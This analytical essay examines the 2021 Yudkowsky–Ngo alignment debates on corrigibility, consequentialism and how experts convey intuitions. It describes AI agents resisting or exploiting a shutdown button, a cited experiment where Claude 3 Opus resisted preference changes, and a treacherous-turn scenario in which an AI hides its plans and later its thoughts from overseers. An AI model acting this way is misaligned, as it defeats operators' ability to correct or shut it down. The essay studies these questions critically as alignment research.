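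A reader can learn from the sentence about coffee that agents resist shutdown. Someone who has done the exercise has also seen an agent fight the button, neglect it, press it and exploit it, all by following the same rule. They can begin to guess where the next repair will fail, which is a small-scale intuition. The exercise also allows a fair version of the new-case test. A teacher could stop before the drones, ask the learner what will happen to them, and check the answer with arithmetic instead of asking Yudkowsky.

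The casino guide includes practice problems in its footnotes for other readers, and its author admits to having read the original paper and missed how simple its results were. Written exercises therefore do exist for this part of the subject, which is more encouraging than Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect.

### Agents that do not calculate

The whole exercise assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Yudkowsky expected listeners to promise an agent that is good at getting things done but uses no explicit expected utilities. He would then have to teach them why any capable agent relies on certain structures, and he told Ngo that he had tried once or twice to write that explanation, without success.

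MIRI's researchers compare the exercise to one in a physics textbook. A student who can't work out how a perfect sphere rolls down a perfectly smooth slope will do even worse with real slopes. They also say that the complications of the real world don't make the shutdown problem any easier. In physics, complications sometimes make a problem easier. A box always slides to the bottom of a frictionless slope, however gentle, but a real box on a gentle slope usually stays where it is. A student who had done only the textbook exercise would confidently predict that the real box slides too.

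Ngo suspected that real AI systems have something like friction. On 14 September he said that even powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky answered that we learn very little from this unless we can say in which direction the messiness changes things. Ngo thought we could, and that it makes real systems less like the abstraction.

A reader of *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* suggested an agent that knows its idea of what is valuable may be mistaken, as if some of the casino's money were counterfeit. It would treat an order to shut down as a sign that it had gone wrong, and comply so that its makers could improve it. The homework Yudkowsky described to Ngo had already included a similar proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky thinks it fails because the AI stops deferring once it has learned all it can from us. MIRI's researchers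 imagine the AI working out in advance what it would eventually conclude from watching people, then ignoring them as they wave frantically to tell it that it has made a mistake.

In his introduction to a podcast interview, Robert Wiblin says the AI researcher Max Harms thinks the trouble comes from adding deference to other goals. Harms would train an AI to defer to human control and give it no other goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes deliberately building an agent that wants to be shut down. Its makers might lock its shutdown button in a safe that it can open only by breaking a code. Until it can break the code, it has to keep being useful, and if it ever becomes a dangerous hacker, it switches itself off.

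Yudkowsky could call each of these another perpetual motion machine, but that would be unfair to Goldstein, whose design depends on understanding what an agent does when it prefers shutdown. A person can learn the exercise's lesson and use it in a way its inventor would reject.

A reader of *Why corrigibility is hard and important* went further in 2025 and wrote that these puzzles basically don't matter for how agents built on language models behave. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed very unlikely to the reader to hack into Anthropic, its maker, to prevent its own retirement. MIRI's researchers cite a 2024 experiment in which an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, resisted changes to its preferences, but the reader believes that such experiments have other explanations. Even if that is right, the good behaviour of one model in 2025 is weak evidence about much more capable ones. The exercise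 cannot settle the matter either, because it assumes the kind of agent whose relevance is in dispute. Judging whether a real system is similar enough to that agent requires the intuition that Yudkowsky was trying to convey.

### "You have not done the homework"

Ngo was willing to be taught, and on 8 September he offered to switch off "skeptical-discussion-mode" and turn on "learning-mode". Yudkowsky sometimes asked Ngo to guess what he would say next, but never had him work through any of the exercises he named. Yudkowsky mentioned the shutdown button and moved on. He told Ngo to meditate on the planner for hypothetical situations until he could see how close it was to a dangerous planner, which gave away the answer.

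Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to doing an exercise on 14 September. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo might take agents whose choices supposedly break the rules of expected utility and, "a few dozen times", find trades that would drain their money. Ngo offered an agent whose sense of honour makes it pass up money, and Yudkowsky started analysing the case himself. He thought that conveying these ideas takes a long discussion, and he was reluctant to repeat the task in a chat because he had already been working on it privately with Ajeya Cotra. Ngo remained unconvinced, but he did no exercises, so this doesn't show that they are necessary or that they would have worked.

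The claim is also hard to refute as Yudkowsky states it. He says he has an unusual talent for this kind of mathematics, so other people need many more exercises than he did, and he has no good sense of which ones. That may be true, and experts do forget the steps they skipped. But if Ngo had done fifty exercises and still disagreed, Yudkowsky could have said that Ngo needed a hundred, or different ones.

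The commenter TurnTrout complained about a similar appeal in a discussion of *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*. Yudkowsky had jokingly written as a time traveller from a world where the early hopes for alignment had failed. TurnTrout knew it was a joke, but objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to believe in a disaster on the word of someone who claimed to have survived it. "I have done the exercises and you have not" can work in the same way, because listeners can defer to it or ignore it but can't check it.

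Some people have done a lot of this homework. Yudkowsky says that a roomful of people at a workshop spent several days inventing more and more complicated systems that would allow shutdown, all of which failed. MIRI's researchers say that the mathematicians at their workshops included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody had a really good idea. They add that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory, so the failures don't prove that it has no solution. For the homework argument, it would be more useful to know whether the participants left with Yudkowsky's intuition. Someone could have shown them a new design before and after the workshop and counted how many found the flaw. If days of practice made no difference, that would count against the argument.

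A less kind explanation for the many failed attempts to explain consequentialism is that the concept has no clear edges. Yudkowsky said he could stare at a case like the agent with a sense of honour for a few seconds and see how it steers towards some result. Ngo objected that people often don't regard their concepts as a means to anything. Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's understanding of their own consequentialism, not a departure from it. (They later found that they had been talking past each other about whether the agent or an observer was supposed to see the connection.) But if behaviour that serves an end counts as consequentialism, and behaviour that seems to serve none only shows that the agent doesn't know its own ends, it is hard to think of anything that would count against the idea.

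Yudkowsky knows the danger, and complained on 14 September that listeners take him for the sort of person who explains everything wrong with the world by "capitalism" and can stretch the word to fit any case. By contrast, he thinks a real generalisation limits what one should expect to see. That is a good standard, and in the same session Ngo asked him to meet it by naming predictions that had come true.

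Parts of the idea are precise. The arithmetic of the button gives definite answers. Yudkowsky also ranks tasks by how dangerous they are, which someone with only a slogan could not do. He told Ngo that an AI that does science only on observations it had no part in causing would be more dangerous than one that does mathematics, but maybe less dangerous than one that runs experiments.

It is unclear how far a real system can depart from the ideal before the conclusions stop holding. Yudkowsky says that humans contain only fragments of consequentialism, and that what they do works only insofar as those fragments imitate the whole. Ngo could have memorized the definition and still had no way to tell how much imitation is enough.

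### A bias with a known direction

Yudkowsky thought that people who had not done the homework could at least notice that their ignorance biases their estimates in a known direction.

On 5 September, Ngo said he could imagine an AI far better than any human at proving theorems, with no goals in the real world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimates were predictably biased, because he didn't know what proving theorems requires and so imagined the abilities involved as more separate than they are. If Ngo knew how people reuse their thinking about handaxes and about each other when they do mathematics, Yudkowsky argued, he would find it more plausible that an AI's skill at theorems could spread in the other direction. Yudkowsky wanted Ngo to see that learning these details would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view, and that he should therefore move closer already, without having to take the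 details on trust.

A person's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose Ngo gives a 30 per cent chance that an AI superb at mathematics would be close to a dangerous one. If he is certain that understanding mathematical thought would raise this to 60 per cent, he should say 60 per cent now. But if he thinks it is equally likely to raise the figure to 50 per cent or lower it to 10, he should stay at 30. So the argument is sound, but it should persuade only someone who already expects to find that the abilities have a lot in common.

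Ngo replied that there is also a bias in the other direction. As long as we don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities, we tend to lump them together as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or the separate parts of the brain that serve them, would be much more inclined to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear. Ngo then applied the point to goals. He said that emotions and reward signals that evolved long ago drive people to pursue things, and that without them we would be much safer but not that much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky didn't say how his earlier agreement affected his own argument. He answered that if pattern recognition alone were enough for a pivotal act, it would instantly become the prime direction for research.

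The admission weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. If ignorance can make abilities look either too separate or too much alike, then Ngo can't tell from ignorance alone which way to change his view. People who thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess saw abilities as too much alike, while Hanson saw them as too separate. Yudkowsky admitted that he was tempted to make Hanson's mistake by saying that a future language model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle with those sides. But Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, had shown that the two skills are closely related. He could still argue that people who work on AI safety make Hanson's mistake more often than the other one, but he would need a count of cases to support that.

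He had not had much luck with the fallback either. On 14 September he said that if someone told him how an exercise would change his mind, he would save time by changing it straight away, but that many other people seemed to lack this habit and "insist on learning things the hard way". There is a good reason to do the exercise, because someone who adopts its conclusion without doing it has changed a probability but still can't say what proving a theorem has in common with chipping a handaxe.

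## What the speakers took from the 2021 conversations

Ngo did none of Yudkowsky's exercises, but he kept writing down what he thought Yudkowsky believed, and several times he guessed what Yudkowsky would say next. These summaries and guesses are the best evidence of how much he took from the conversations.

### Ngo's summaries

Ngo wrote his summaries as short speeches, some labelled "Eliezer, summarized by Richard". Yudkowsky mostly corrected how strongly they stated his claims. On 8 September, Ngo said that an AI able to solve very difficult problems "will need to be able to" search in a general way. Yudkowsky answered that very little is universally necessary, and that he was talking about the kinds of AGI that people are likely to build first. On 9 September he objected a second time to Ngo's sentence about alignment techniques, because the new wording still contained "will". On 10 September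 he changed a claim that it will be very hard to constrain an AI's search into a claim that he doesn't currently see how to do it.

Soares thought Ngo probably understood the distinction already. In his notes of 12 September, he suggested that Ngo state that Yudkowsky considers safe designs possible but unlikely to arise by default and slow to master. He also suggested that Yudkowsky acknowledge that Ngo probably knew this, since "you can't" is reasonable shorthand for "we aren't on course to have the time". These two statements would have settled one part of the restatement test in a few minutes, but the next session opened on a different subject.

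Yudkowsky also complained that Ngo kept presenting whatever Yudkowsky had just talked about as Yudkowsky's key idea. He connected this with a wider failure among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, to pass an ideological Turing test (ITT) for MIRI, which would require stating MIRI's views as convincingly as the people who hold them. He offered two unflattering explanations. Listeners might enjoy seeing MIRI as obsessed with odd concepts, or they might prefer to think they need only hear MIRI out politely.

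Ngo's own explanation was simpler. He had stressed the Outcome Pump because Yudkowsky said that a similar story had helped Yudkowsky himself understand optimisation, and he had stressed consequentialism because it kept coming up. These were reasonable inferences, since a listener who hears about one concept for hours has little reason to think it is a side issue. Ngo asked what role consequentialism did play if it wasn't central.

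One misunderstanding remained after the editing. Yudkowsky had told people to hold their minds open for a miracle. On 14 September, he and Ngo discovered that Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability, and so had not heard this as practical advice. Yudkowsky meant a favourable surprise that his model does not predict and that people should prepare to exploit. He put the chance of one saving us below 10 per cent, largely because we seem so unprepared to use it. Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree".

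Ngo's summary of the previous session had included Yudkowsky's remark about miracles, and Yudkowsky had not corrected it. This is a weakness of the restatement test, because two people can approve the same sentence while meaning different things by it.

### The laser and the compile error

Yudkowsky was happier with a restatement by his colleague Soares. On 8 September, Yudkowsky had compared a chain of sound reasoning to the photons in a laser, which all point the same way although nothing checks each one. Four days later, Soares adapted this by comparing a plan to a laser in fog. Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY", then added that it at least conveyed the point to him, but that he already knew why it was true.

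Soares's use of the laser comparison is good evidence that he had the intuition, because he extended a comparison about reasoning to cover the shutdown problem. He also came up with his own example, a start-up plan that makes its founder rich nearly every time, whatever competitors do. To work so reliably, the plan must include ways of recovering from setbacks, perhaps including superhuman methods for finding and exploiting rivals' weak points. Soares thought such a plan would be frightening no matter who or what wrote it. But he had already written the 2015 corrigibility paper with Yudkowsky, so he is unlikely to have learned the intuition from the chat.

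Soares guessed that Ngo also understood the argument, might even accept it, and disagreed only with the claim that saving the world requires plans like lasers. He asked Ngo for a paraphrase to check this. If he was right, much of the effort to explain consequentialism was going into a point Ngo already understood.

Jaan Tallinn had more trouble. In written comments from 18 to 20 September, he and Yudkowsky discussed Soares's phrase "the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". Tallinn could not see how to separate the two, because a plan sophisticated enough to say what to do in every situation starts to look like a thinking system. Yudkowsky tried saying that consequentialism can be visible in the path through time instead of in the intent behind it. Tallinn answered that he now got a "compile error", the message programmers see when a computer cannot make sense of their code.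 He said this part of the debate had left him more confused, which he guessed was a form of progress.

Tallinn already thought a runaway AI in a laboratory was more likely than other AI catastrophes, though he was less confident about it than Yudkowsky. He shared much of Yudkowsky's conclusion but could not restate one of the ideas behind it. Ngo could restate that idea better, even though he rejected more of the conclusion.

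### Guessing the next answer

On 5 September, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict why he thought solving scientific problems would be trickier than proving theorems. Ngo suggested that a computer can check a proof, whereas people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Yudkowsky said this was one factor. Ngo then guessed that science requires a lot of knowledge about the real world. Yudkowsky accepted this too but rephrased it, saying the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and so has to model it in the first place.

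Yudkowsky then gave a third reason, which Ngo had not guessed. Science often involves thinking up experiments. An AI that does this searches for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between two hypotheses, which is already a kind of planning.

Ngo guessed two of the three reasons but missed the one that depends most directly on consequentialism. A thoughtful researcher who had never heard of Yudkowsky could have guessed the other two.

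A few minutes later, Ngo said he could imagine an AI scientist with very little self-awareness. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that self-modelling is a deep pattern that AGIs are very likely to have. Yudkowsky instead used the example of the red and blue cars to argue that an AI might never need to model itself to do science, yet be so close to doing so that it could stumble across the ability by accident. His claim was about what such a system could easily become, rather than what it would contain. Yudkowsky's corrections to "will" and "need to" concerned a similar mistake, which suggests that the wording mattered more than Soares thought.

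Yudkowsky rejected one of Ngo's guesses most firmly on 8 September, after asking him to predict his objection to a non-consequentialist planning system. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky would say that people who train a planner by giving feedback on its plans can't ensure that it learns to make good plans instead of plans that get good feedback. Yudkowsky restated this in his own terms, then set it aside by asking Ngo to suppose that the training works and the planner does exactly what its makers wanted. Even then, he said, asking for a non-consequentialist planner was asking for "nonwet water".

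Ngo had named a danger that arises when training goes wrong. Yudkowsky does worry about that, but his point here was about a danger that remains even if training goes right. Someone could know many of Yudkowsky's concerns and still confuse the two.

Ngo was better at predicting Yudkowsky's verdicts. Later that day he mentioned two possible pivotal acts. One was monitoring every AGI project closely enough for the US and China to work together, and the other was producing evidence of danger strong enough to scare world leaders into holding AI back. He correctly predicted that Yudkowsky would not think these pivotal enough. Yudkowsky objected that governments would never agree to strict enough monitoring, and that arguments so compelling would require an AI with superhuman skill at manipulating people, which he thought was about the worst skill to try to make safe. Ngo had not predicted any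 reasons, and anyone who had watched Yudkowsky reject earlier proposals would have made the same prediction.

Ngo had less success when the question was about everyday products. On 14 September he asked what impressive technology companies might sell before AGI kills everyone. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by online anime companions that hold humanlike conversations, and Ngo was surprised that he didn't name something more advanced. Ngo was still thinking about what AI would be able to do, while Yudkowsky had chosen a product because companies could release it without regulatory approval.

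### The planner and the potion

Ngo said nonwet water was a good example of what Yudkowsky had been trying to explain. He then proposed the planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Because he came up with this case himself, it comes close to a new-case test. After Yudkowsky explained why such a planner would still be dangerous, Ngo said they were "getting closer to the same page now".

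Ngo then imagined training that keeps only the broad details of each plan. He thought such a plan might have one component that cooperates with whoever carries it out and another that is adversarial towards them. Training might make the adversarial component small. Yudkowsky compared this to hoping to keep only the Good Part of a potion that also has a Bad Part.

Yudkowsky thought Ngo had understood one example and then immediately repeated the mistake in another. In his view, Ngo was relying on the AI to respect a distinction that people draw between outputs that help its operators and outputs that deceive them. An AI that searches for outputs leading to a result has no need to make that distinction.

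But Ngo had said that the two components did not differ in type and that he didn't think they were separable. He claimed only that one might be much larger than the other. He compared them to moving around and thinking, which are not fundamentally different kinds of human action, although evolution has left us with a significant internal split between them.

Ngo has the stronger case in this exchange, because Yudkowsky was attacking a view that Ngo had disowned. When Ngo asked about a planner that spends 1 per cent of its time on manipulation, Yudkowsky answered that the share would have to be so small that the AI never completes a single thought about how to kill its operators. That may well be right, but it treats Ngo's proposal as a question of degree, which is how Ngo intended it.

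The 2021 conversations do not show that Ngo could use Yudkowsky's intuition. Yudkowsky kept asking what work the planner was supposed to do. He wrote a one-line program that outputs an instruction for Ngo to go and save the world. The program is a perfectly safe source of high-level plans, but it is useless because it leaves the difficult thinking to Ngo. Ngo replied that he had no particular world-saving plan in mind and only wanted to get clearer about consequentialism. Someone using Yudkowsky's intuition would have started with the task, because he thinks the danger lies there. But Yudkowsky also explained each answer, so neither of them found out what Ngo would have done unaided.

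Ngo later drew a conclusion on his own from a different idea of Yudkowsky's. In a session held after Ngo had written up his own position, the two discussed how much real science universities produce. Yudkowsky thought that many papers merely rearrange scientific-sounding sentences. Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky's view did not rule out narrow AIs producing well-reviewed papers. Yudkowsky looked for an example and found an article about three MIT students who had fooled scientific journals. This is a small success on the new-case test, though the idea was about scientific institutions and Ngo needed only ordinary logic to apply it.

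### A test that Yudkowsky had kept back

Yudkowsky had been saving a new-case test of his own, but gave it up while answering Tallinn. Tallinn had asked what it would concretely mean for an AI in training to enter a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well only until it can safely stop. Yudkowsky described an AI that plots openly at first, then works out that people will react to what they see, so it hides its plans and waits. Its operators see the plotting stop and congratulate themselves on fixing the problem.

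He said he could have produced most of this in 2005 or 2010, and that it required no great insight into AI. He had been waiting to see whether anyone else in the field would come up with it. Now that he had published the answer, he could no longer use it as a test, because others could recite it, and he saw a "vast gap" between reciting such ideas and generating them unprompted.

That is the difference between the new-case test and the restatement test, so Yudkowsky clearly thought about what would count as understanding him. But his own test was poor, because the people taking it did not know they were being tested and only he could mark it. A researcher might have thought of the same scenario and never written it down, or written it somewhere he did not look.

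Tallinn and Yudkowsky then found a better one. Tallinn wanted to know whether he could turn the scenario into a program for a gridworld, a simple simulated board on which an artificial agent moves. He had once used a gridworld to show a prominent AI researcher the control problem, presenting it as a search through every state of the board, including the state of the agent's off button. By his account, the researcher first dismissed the problem as science fiction and ended by asking why anyone would give an AI the wrong utility function.

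Yudkowsky described five stages of AI to Tallinn. At the first, an AI only repeats behaviour that has worked before. At the second it can imagine new plans, and at the third its plans can span long periods. At the fourth it hides its actions because it has worked out how people will respond to them, and at the fifth it hides its thoughts from people who have tools for reading them. Tallinn matched the first stage to a familiar kind of learning program, and the next three to programs that explore a tree of possible futures, with more time or more detail about humans added at each stage. He could not see how to program the fifth. Yudkowsky said that Tallinn's understanding was plausibly correct, and that the fifth stage was much harder to specify.

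Tallinn had not written any of the programs, so he may have been too confident about the first four. But he had a way to find the limits of his understanding without relying on Yudkowsky's approval, which Ngo never had for consequentialism.

### Yudkowsky's understanding of Ngo

Yudkowsky came to understand Ngo's position far less well than Ngo came to understand his. On 5 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he could summarise it. Yudkowsky was not sure he could without making a straw man of it, because he couldn't see why an AI that proves theorems would tell us much about one that solves alignment. Ngo explained that he saw alignment as one particularly hard scientific problem, and had started with theorems because they were a clearer case. Yudkowsky's admission was useful because it prompted this explanation, but he still did not attempt the summary.

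At the end of the next session, Soares hoped that Yudkowsky would understand Ngo's complaint about abstractions well enough to paraphrase it to Ngo's satisfaction. On 14 September, after Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about whether a theory needs successful predictions, Soares proposed that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said that he would have more trouble than usual, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. Ngo had already told him that he had never recommended feeling helpless, and only thought Yudkowsky was moving too quickly past a warning sign. They dropped the matter and moved on to discussing governments.

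Yudkowsky came closer to describing Ngo's view when nobody had asked him to paraphrase it. Earlier that day he had said that Ngo seemed to expect a particular miracle involving consequentialism, and that his own model ruled out something that Ngo's allowed. Ngo called this partially correct, but said he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong.

Yudkowsky also used Ngo's point about how little knowledge genes carry, which Ngo called the genetic bottleneck. He agreed with it immediately, and about 40 minutes later cited it as something that the builders of a safer theorem-prover should avoid imposing. On 8 September, when Ngo alluded to the bottleneck without naming it, Yudkowsky answered "Huh???" and Soares had to explain. But later that month Yudkowsky used it again with Tallinn. He described a possible scheme for building an AI that generalises less widely than people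 do because it has enormous matrices to store knowledge in, but pointed out that the AI might also fail to generalise whatever it had learned about accepting correction. He could certainly work with the idea of the bottleneck, though he may have known about it already.

The imbalance came partly from their roles. Ngo said on 14 September that he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models instead of making specific claims, which gave Yudkowsky less to restate. Yudkowsky also tends to see optimism about alignment as ignorance of the obstacles. If that was all Ngo's optimism was, Yudkowsky had little to learn from him, but he had to understand Ngo's position before he could know this.

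In notes that appeared alongside comments by Tallinn and Yudkowsky, Soares wrote that Ngo was trying to find out why Yudkowsky was so confident about the period between today's AI and superintelligence. Yudkowsky apparently expected dangerous AI to arrive quite suddenly, in a world much like the present one, without anything half as dangerous having mattered first. Supporting this requires showing that even the weakest system that could make a difference will be coherent, not just extremely capable ones. Soares thought Ngo's questions kept failing to address this, because Yudkowsky would answer that his model allowed for strange, half-general AI for a while, or would talk about superintelligence.

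Tallinn thought this was an excellent summary. The published notes include no reply from Ngo or Yudkowsky, so we can't tell whether it would have passed the restatement test. Still, Soares, who shares most of Yudkowsky's outlook, found a definite argument in what Ngo had said.

### Who changed their mind

After the second session, Ngo said he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, "if not the actual details and texture". At the end of the third, he again said he had a reasonable broad outline, but he had not changed his mind much, perhaps because he hadn't taken the time to internalise the views. He expected his opinions to shift towards Yudkowsky's once he had thought about those views, though probably not most of the way.

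Yudkowsky had argued that people who can foresee such a shift in their views should make it immediately. Eleven days later, in his 25 September write-up, Ngo reported that he had found the arguments about consequentialism "less convincing than I expected". If he had changed his view in advance because he expected those arguments to become more convincing to him, he would have had to reverse the change.

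He had nevertheless become more worried about AI, for a different reason. In the write-up he ranked past efforts by how much competent power governments had applied to them, from the bans on chemical and biological weapons up to the Second World War. He guessed that a US and Chinese ban on highly autonomous AI would take about as much competent power as the fight against climate change, and a joint AGI project about as much as the Apollo programme. But he expected governments and wider society to apply only about as much as they had against Covid. He called the comparisons wild speculations, but concluded from them that he had been too optimistic about governance when the debate began.

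Ngo's estimate of the risk moved towards Yudkowsky's, but the intuition about consequentialism, which Yudkowsky had worked hardest to convey, persuaded him less than he had expected. Someone who asked Ngo only how dangerous he thought AI was would have concluded that Yudkowsky had conveyed this intuition successfully. Ngo also changed his mind partly by working through a list of cases on his own, which resembles the homework Yudkowsky recommends, although the cases were about politics.

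Rohin Shah, who was reading the logs, changed his views less. Yudkowsky had argued on 14 September that regulation limits what AI can add to the economy more than technology does. For example, companies already know how to build houses cheaply, but rules prevent them from doing it. He argued that regulation would not stop an AI from destroying the world with microscopic machines. On 21 September Shah called this a fair point. It made him expect somewhat less AI in use before dangerous systems arrive, but he wasn't sure how much it changed his estimate of the chance of doom. Ngo did not find the argument very compelling, though he admitted he had no strong arguments against it at the time.

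Yudkowsky also changed his mind somewhat, after Carl Shulman commented on Ngo's write-up. Yudkowsky had compared banning AI to banning advanced metal-forging, which would require military threats against former allies. Shulman replied that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print their circuits. On 4 October, Yudkowsky said he now thought controlling AI chips might take cooperation on the scale of the First World War instead of the Second. He and Shulman agreed that if ASML vanished, the world could probably not replace it in two years but could in ten. Shulman mentioned tacit knowledge as one reason such a supply chain is hard to copy.

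Shulman and Yudkowsky settled this in a few written comments. Yudkowsky already knew how to think about bans and needed only a fact about chips, which is easy to convey in writing. Shah's update was similar, since he could follow the argument about permits without learning a new way of thinking.

### How far the format was to blame

The conditions were not ideal. The first session ended at 11.30 p.m. Ngo's time. In the second he apologised for a muddled question, saying he was getting tired, and near the end of the third he said he was sleepy. Yudkowsky was on a 600-calorie diet and ate his first food of the day during the breaks.

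The conversations also wandered. On 14 September, Ngo suspected that continuing in the same way would bring sharply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thought that somebody, perhaps Soares, should stop every digression into abstractions or into how to hold the discussion. Ngo was not so sure, because some of the abstractions seemed important to the discussion. Yudkowsky had himself asked for concrete cases, and later said he was surprised at how badly he had stuck to them.

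Ngo's write-up removed several of these problems. He stated his own position, had time to choose his words, and let the others comment when they were awake. The write-up also produced new disagreements, but these were easier to pin down. For example, Ngo imagined a species no more intelligent in general than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed that it would be superhuman at scientific research. In the later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky used this example to discuss what AI could do without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky guessed that such systems would be worse at science than even a village idiot, which Ngo found interesting because it was a strong prediction.

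Yudkowsky was reluctant to publish what he believed about building AGI, and a better format could not have changed that. Ngo's case rested on an explanation of why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky had a rival explanation but would not give it, and he did not want to argue from a false one because the argument would be unsound.

He returned to his earlier argument that learning the details would predictably bring Ngo closer to his view. Ngo answered that he had once been fairly persuaded by the argument that AI will improve very fast because humans did, but had become less convinced when he looked into how humans had done it. He now thought that a sharp cultural shift had helped humans, and that nothing similar would happen while people trained AIs.

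Soares asked Yudkowsky to withdraw or clarify the claim. Yudkowsky said he did not know how to make the argument for exactly what Ngo cared about, partly because he did not understand Ngo's exact model. He could have shared his secrets in a private conversation, but he would still have needed to find out what Ngo thought before choosing the details that might change Ngo's mind.

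## Checking an intuition by what it predicts

Most people who hear Yudkowsky's argument will never do fifty exercises or learn his secrets in private. They can still ask how often he has been right, as a patient can with a doctor whose reasoning she cannot follow. Ngo tried this on 14 September 2021 by asking for successful predictions that people had made with expected utility theory. He later explained that he wanted to know what outside observers should believe if they don't have time to absorb Yudkowsky's intuitions and judge them for themselves. He had no objection to Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions.

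### An earlier abstraction

One of Yudkowsky's intuitions already had a track record. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he had stressed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI gets better at making itself better. By 2021, AI had advanced a long way through deep learning, which trains large neural networks with a lot of data and computing power, and no AI had needed to redesign itself. Ngo had this in mind when he complained that Yudkowsky deferred too much to one abstraction.

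Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake, but described it as a correct argument about the wrong subject. He had claimed that self-improvement could carry an AI far beyond human level once it was capable enough, and nothing had refuted that. But he was so focused on Hanson's objections that he missed a more boring way those objections could fail: simply using thousands of chips on a problem would work. He compared this to a start-up that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

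Ngo replied that such an argument has a hidden premise that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. With that premise included, the old argument was wrong after all. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he had learned to state such premises explicitly. Ngo then pointed out that the argument from consequentialism to extinction needs the same premise, and that any surprising revolution in AI would make it harder to believe, even if nobody can say which revolution to expect. Yudkowsky asked why the surprise should come in that particular place.

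Yudkowsky's question is fair, but Ngo was asking only for less confidence. The episode is also more directly relevant to their dispute than Yudkowsky acknowledged. He may have been right about what a self-improving AI could do, but he was wrong about what would happen first, and Ngo's doubts about consequentialism are mostly about what will happen first.

### Facts that everyone already knew

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent about 50 minutes on whether expected utility had made any successful predictions. Ngo began by asking about economics. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained our ancestors to run around the savanna and their descendants went to the moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions. Yudkowsky answered that people rarely credit the theory with any, because they have already noticed most of what it predicts.

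Yudkowsky illustrated this with evolutionary psychology, which explains human minds by what helped our ancestors to reproduce. It predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic first thinks this means dressing up for dates. When told it means orgasms, the sceptic objects that this is common sense and not an advance prediction. Yudkowsky thinks the sceptic is overlooking the best evidence there is, because if evolution had not shaped our minds, we might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

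He offered similar predictions for expected utility. People will want some things more than others, think some outcomes are more likely than others, and prefer actions that will probably lead to what they want most. If a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it.

Yudkowsky is right that old facts can support a theory, because a fact favours whichever theory makes it more probable, whether or not anyone knew the fact beforehand. But how strongly it favours that theory depends on the rival. Suppose expected utility gives a 99 per cent chance that people will want some things more than others, and a rival theory, on which minds only roughly resemble the ideal, gives 95 per cent. The fact then multiplies the odds in favour of expected utility by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Yudkowsky compared his theory with a world in which people's wants have nothing to do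 with reproduction, a comparison that would favour most theories. Ngo's doubts come from a rival theory that predicts the same ordinary facts but makes different predictions about future AI.

Ngo also worried about how people derive predictions from a theory. Evolutionary psychology explains some obvious facts well, but many people have misapplied it, and he thought it was very hard to tell who had done so without asking them to predict something. Yudkowsky said that a theory seems to fit everything only when someone reasons from it badly. Ngo answered that the question was whether Yudkowsky was reasoning correctly from his own theory, and Yudkowsky never gave him a way to check.

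But Ngo also left a question open when Yudkowsky asked what a theory as simple as "people want stuff relatively strongly" ought to predict that no other theory could. Ngo said that deep theories tend to give insight in unexpected places, and that he did not yet know whether this one was deep. With that answer, people could recognize success in hindsight, but they wouldn't know what to look for beforehand.

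Yudkowsky's last defence was that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. He said we can either reason about those two as well as possible, or claim to be humble while relying on some other theory without admitting it. He would love to have detailed predictions confirmed by experiment, but implied that this was unrealistic. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it a bigger omission that the theory had predicted nothing new about either. The two examples are also a weak test because Yudkowsky had both in mind when he formed his idea of optimisation, so it was bound to fit them.

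### The central limit theorem

Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo imagined expected utility as something narrower than it is, and asked whether numbers, addition and probability count as deep theories. Ngo said they do, and that all three had led to novel predictions. When Yudkowsky pressed him for one from probability, Ngo named most applications of the central limit theorem. The theorem says, roughly, that if you add up many independent random quantities, the total follows a bell curve even when the individual quantities do not. You can use it to predict the spread of totals from a thousand dice before you throw them.

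Yudkowsky replied that he should then get credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility. He mentioned optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop searching. Suppose someone interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. They have the best chance of picking the best candidate if they reject roughly the first 37 per cent and then take the next one who beats all of those. Few people would guess that rule. But Yudkowsky thought such results were too easy to claim as predictions, and not very relevant to what goes on inside an AGI. Ngo thought they were better than nothing but reflected shallower properties of the theory.

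Neither example settles much, because a theorem is true whether or not anything in the world meets its conditions. The bell curve fits dice totals well but house prices badly. Similarly, the mathematics of expected utility describes agents that meet its conditions, but it doesn't show how closely a future AI will meet them.

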